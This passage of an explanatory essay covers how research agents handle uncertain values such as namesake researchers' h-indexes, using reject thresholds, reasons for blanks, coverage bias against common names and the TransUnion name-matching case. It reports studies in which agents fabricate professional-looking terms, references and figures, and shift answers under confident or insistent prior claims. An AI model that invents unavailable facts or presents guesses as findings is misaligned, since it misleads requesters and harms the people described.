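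Their method has the agent try again, up to ten times, if its confidence is below a threshold. The best version raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5%, with an average of 3.9 attempts per question. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the program returns the answer with the highest confidence. A program that fills in a table could leave the cell blank instead.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways agents fail when they write long reports. The classification, called DEFT, has 14 types of failure and is based on about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed and merged labels for the failures, then human experts annotated samples and refined the categories.

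The most common type of failure, at 19%, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent adds professional-looking but unsupported terms, methods or references. Another 16% came from not gathering enough information, and 9% from not cross-checking important or conflicting information. Fabrication tended to occur alongside poor retrieval, which fits the idea that agents invent what they can't find.

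These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a report contains a failure. DEFT also has no separate category for true information about the wrong person, an error that a reviewer would easily miss.

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study in which an agent claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years. Such figures aren't public, so the agent probably made the number up. It should have left the figure out and said it wasn't available.

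### Choosing a policy for doubtful values

A confidence threshold is the most direct way to apply the reject rule, and the requester can adjust it to how serious an error would be. But how well it works depends on how accurate the underlying probabilities are.

A program should apply the threshold, because a language model's decision to refuse can depend on the wording of the request. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that didn't settle a question, with or without an earlier claim about the answer. When an earlier assistant message had stated the claim confidently, Gemma refused 31.9 points less often than with no claim. When the user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss refused 41.3 points more often than with no claim. Some of that increase may have come from the test, since the user asked the model to confirm the claim and the scoring counted "I can't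 confirm that" as a refusal.

An agent can require two independent identifiers, such as an institution and a research field, instead of estimating a probability. This rule is easy to explain and audit, but it doesn't account for how many people share the name. With the invented values used earlier, a matching institution and field give a probability of 0.996 if ten people share the name, but only 0.86 if 400 do. If only two people share it, the institution alone gives 0.99, so requiring a second identifier may leave the value blank needlessly. A better rule would require more identifiers for more common names.

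The agent could also give a value for each candidate, as in "33 if you mean the physicist in Leeds, 19 if you mean the chemist in Toronto". This preserves what the agent found and lets the requester choose. It works well in a report or a chat, but in a spreadsheet that needs one number per cell, the agent would have to put the candidates in a separate column.

Finally, the agent can hand the case to a person, as Fellegi and Sunter did with uncertain matches between records. Reviewing the 200 blanks in the earlier example would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. The person may be able to ask the requester for an ORCID identifier or the title of a paper, which could settle the question. Without new information, the person may do no better than the agent. In the Korean test, people got 7 of their 16 answers wrong.

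Human checks can also be worthwhile for values that pass the threshold. If a value has a 0.95 probability of being correct and an error is ten times as bad as a blank, the expected loss from recording the value is half that of a blank. If a reliable check would take less than that in time and effort, it is better to have the value checked.

These policies work well together. An agent could record values with strong evidence, list the candidates when two or three are plausible, and send a person the cases where an error would do the most harm.

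### Giving a reason for each blank

A requester can't tell from an empty cell what to do next, because at least four situations can lead to a blank and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | No profile appears under the name | Try other spellings or another database |
| Identity unproven | A profile matches on name and institution only | Ask for an identifier or a known paper |
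| Sources conflict | Two profiles seem to belong to the same person | Compare their papers, and check for a split record |
| Check failed | The h-index is 41 but the i10-index is 33 | Read the page again with a different converter |

If the agent doesn't record why it left a value blank, people may misinterpret the blank. Some spreadsheet formulas treat an empty cell as zero, which would wrongly give a researcher with no Google Scholar profile an h-index of zero. If the agent left the value blank because it couldn't prove the researcher's identity, someone might also assume that the researcher has no profile, when the agent found several.

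The output format has to allow blank values. Usman's experiments with required fields suggest that a model is more likely to supply a number when the field accepts nothing else. The h-index field should therefore accept an empty value, and a second field should give the reason. If the agent found a doubtful value, it can store it in a third field so that nobody uses it in a calculation by accident.

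Agents may report too few conflicts between sources because they often stop searching before they find a conflicting source. Yang, Zeng and Li added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the correct passage in place. With eight copies, three of the agents retrieved the correct passage for only 20% to 31% of the questions they had answered correctly before the copies were added.

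Agents that retrieved both sides of a conflict still switched to the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% when they retrieved only one side. An agent that has seen only one side can't report the conflict, so a program that uses conflicting sources as a reason to leave a value blank should also require the agent to look for a second source.

### When one namesake is far more likely

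Refusing to answer whenever a name is ambiguous would be unhelpful. If someone asks where Michael Jordan went to college, they almost certainly mean the basketball player. Lee and colleagues note in *AmbigDocs* that when a name usually refers to one person, giving that person's answer can be more useful than not answering.

Under the reject rule, the agent should answer if 98% of the people who ask about a name mean the same person, because the probability is above the 0.9 threshold. But that 98% has to be measured on similar requests. In a list of machine-learning researchers, for example, "Michael Jordan" most likely means Michael I. Jordan, the Berkeley professor.

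The objection is that someone reading a table can't see the assumption. In a written answer, the agent can add "assuming you mean the basketball player", and the requester can correct it. In a spreadsheet, a value that is 98% likely to be right looks the same as one that is 99.9% likely. If 200 cells are each 98% likely to be right, about four will be wrong, and nobody can tell which.

The errors also always affect the same people. Choosing the better-known namesake may be right 98% of the time, but it is wrong every time someone asks about the lesser-known one. A less famous researcher could be listed with someone else's h-index in every table that includes them.

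An agent can reasonably record the value for the more likely person if it states the assumption in another column and the requester hasn't given details that point to someone else. For decisions about individuals, it should first look for evidence of which person the requester means.

### Who gets left out

An agent that leaves uncertain values blank will leave out more people with common names, because it needs more evidence to identify them.

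In the earlier table of 2,000 researchers, 200 have common names. Suppose the agent leaves 60% of the common-name rows blank and 5% of the others. It fills in 1,790 rows, of which only 80 are for people with common names, so their share falls from 10% of the requested rows to 4.5% of the completed ones. If a hiring committee ranks only the researchers with an h-index in the table, it will leave out 120 of the 200 people with common names.

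Studies of names can have the same problem. In their comparison of how well researcher databases handle names, Zhao and Chen excluded names that appeared with more than three email addresses, as well as addresses for which their agents found no information. This made the remaining authors easier to identify but removed many of the hardest names. Error rates for people with the most common names could therefore be higher than those they report.

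The effect also differs between countries. Of the email addresses that still needed sorting after this exclusion, 69% belonged to authors in China. (The paper gives 35% for American authors, which brings the total above 100%, so either it counts some addresses twice or one of the figures is wrong.) An agent with a strict threshold would probably leave out more Chinese researchers than American ones.

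A statistician could partly correct for this by giving more weight to the common-name rows that the agent filled in. In the example, the agent filled in 80 of 200, so each would count 2.5 times. This restores the group's share but assumes that the 120 missing people resemble the other 80. They may not, because the agent can more easily identify people who keep their profiles up to date, and Zhao and Chen warn that researchers who maintain their own profiles may be a biased group.

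Lowering the threshold for common names would fill more cells, but often with other people's values. It would be better to run extra searches for those rows, request identifiers, or have a person review them. The team should also report coverage separately for common and rare names, so that users of the table can see who is missing.

### Name-only matching in US consumer reports

US credit reporting shows what can happen when a company records a match on the name alone. The credit bureau TransUnion sold a service that compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It didn't compare dates of birth or any other details. If the names matched, TransUnion added an alert to the person's credit report, describing the name as a potential match.

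In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing such an alert, so his wife bought it instead. He sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files, and a jury found that the company had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the inaccurate alerts. The majority reasoned that the others had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts. The ruling did not approve of matching by name alone.

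The alert listed Ramirez as only a potential match, but the dealer still turned him away. So labelling a value as doubtful may not be enough if the people who use it treat it as fact. The error also harmed Ramirez, who hadn't asked for the search. When an agent records values about people, the error penalty in its reject rule should include the harm to them as well as the inconvenience to the requester.

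In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees credit reporting, issued an advisory opinion concluding that matching by name alone does not meet the accuracy requirement of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It also warned that mistaken matches were likely to be more common among Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because those groups have less variety in their surnames. People with common names can therefore be harmed by wrong matches if the matching threshold is low and by blanks if it is high.

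The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the withdrawal did not change the Act's accuracy requirement.
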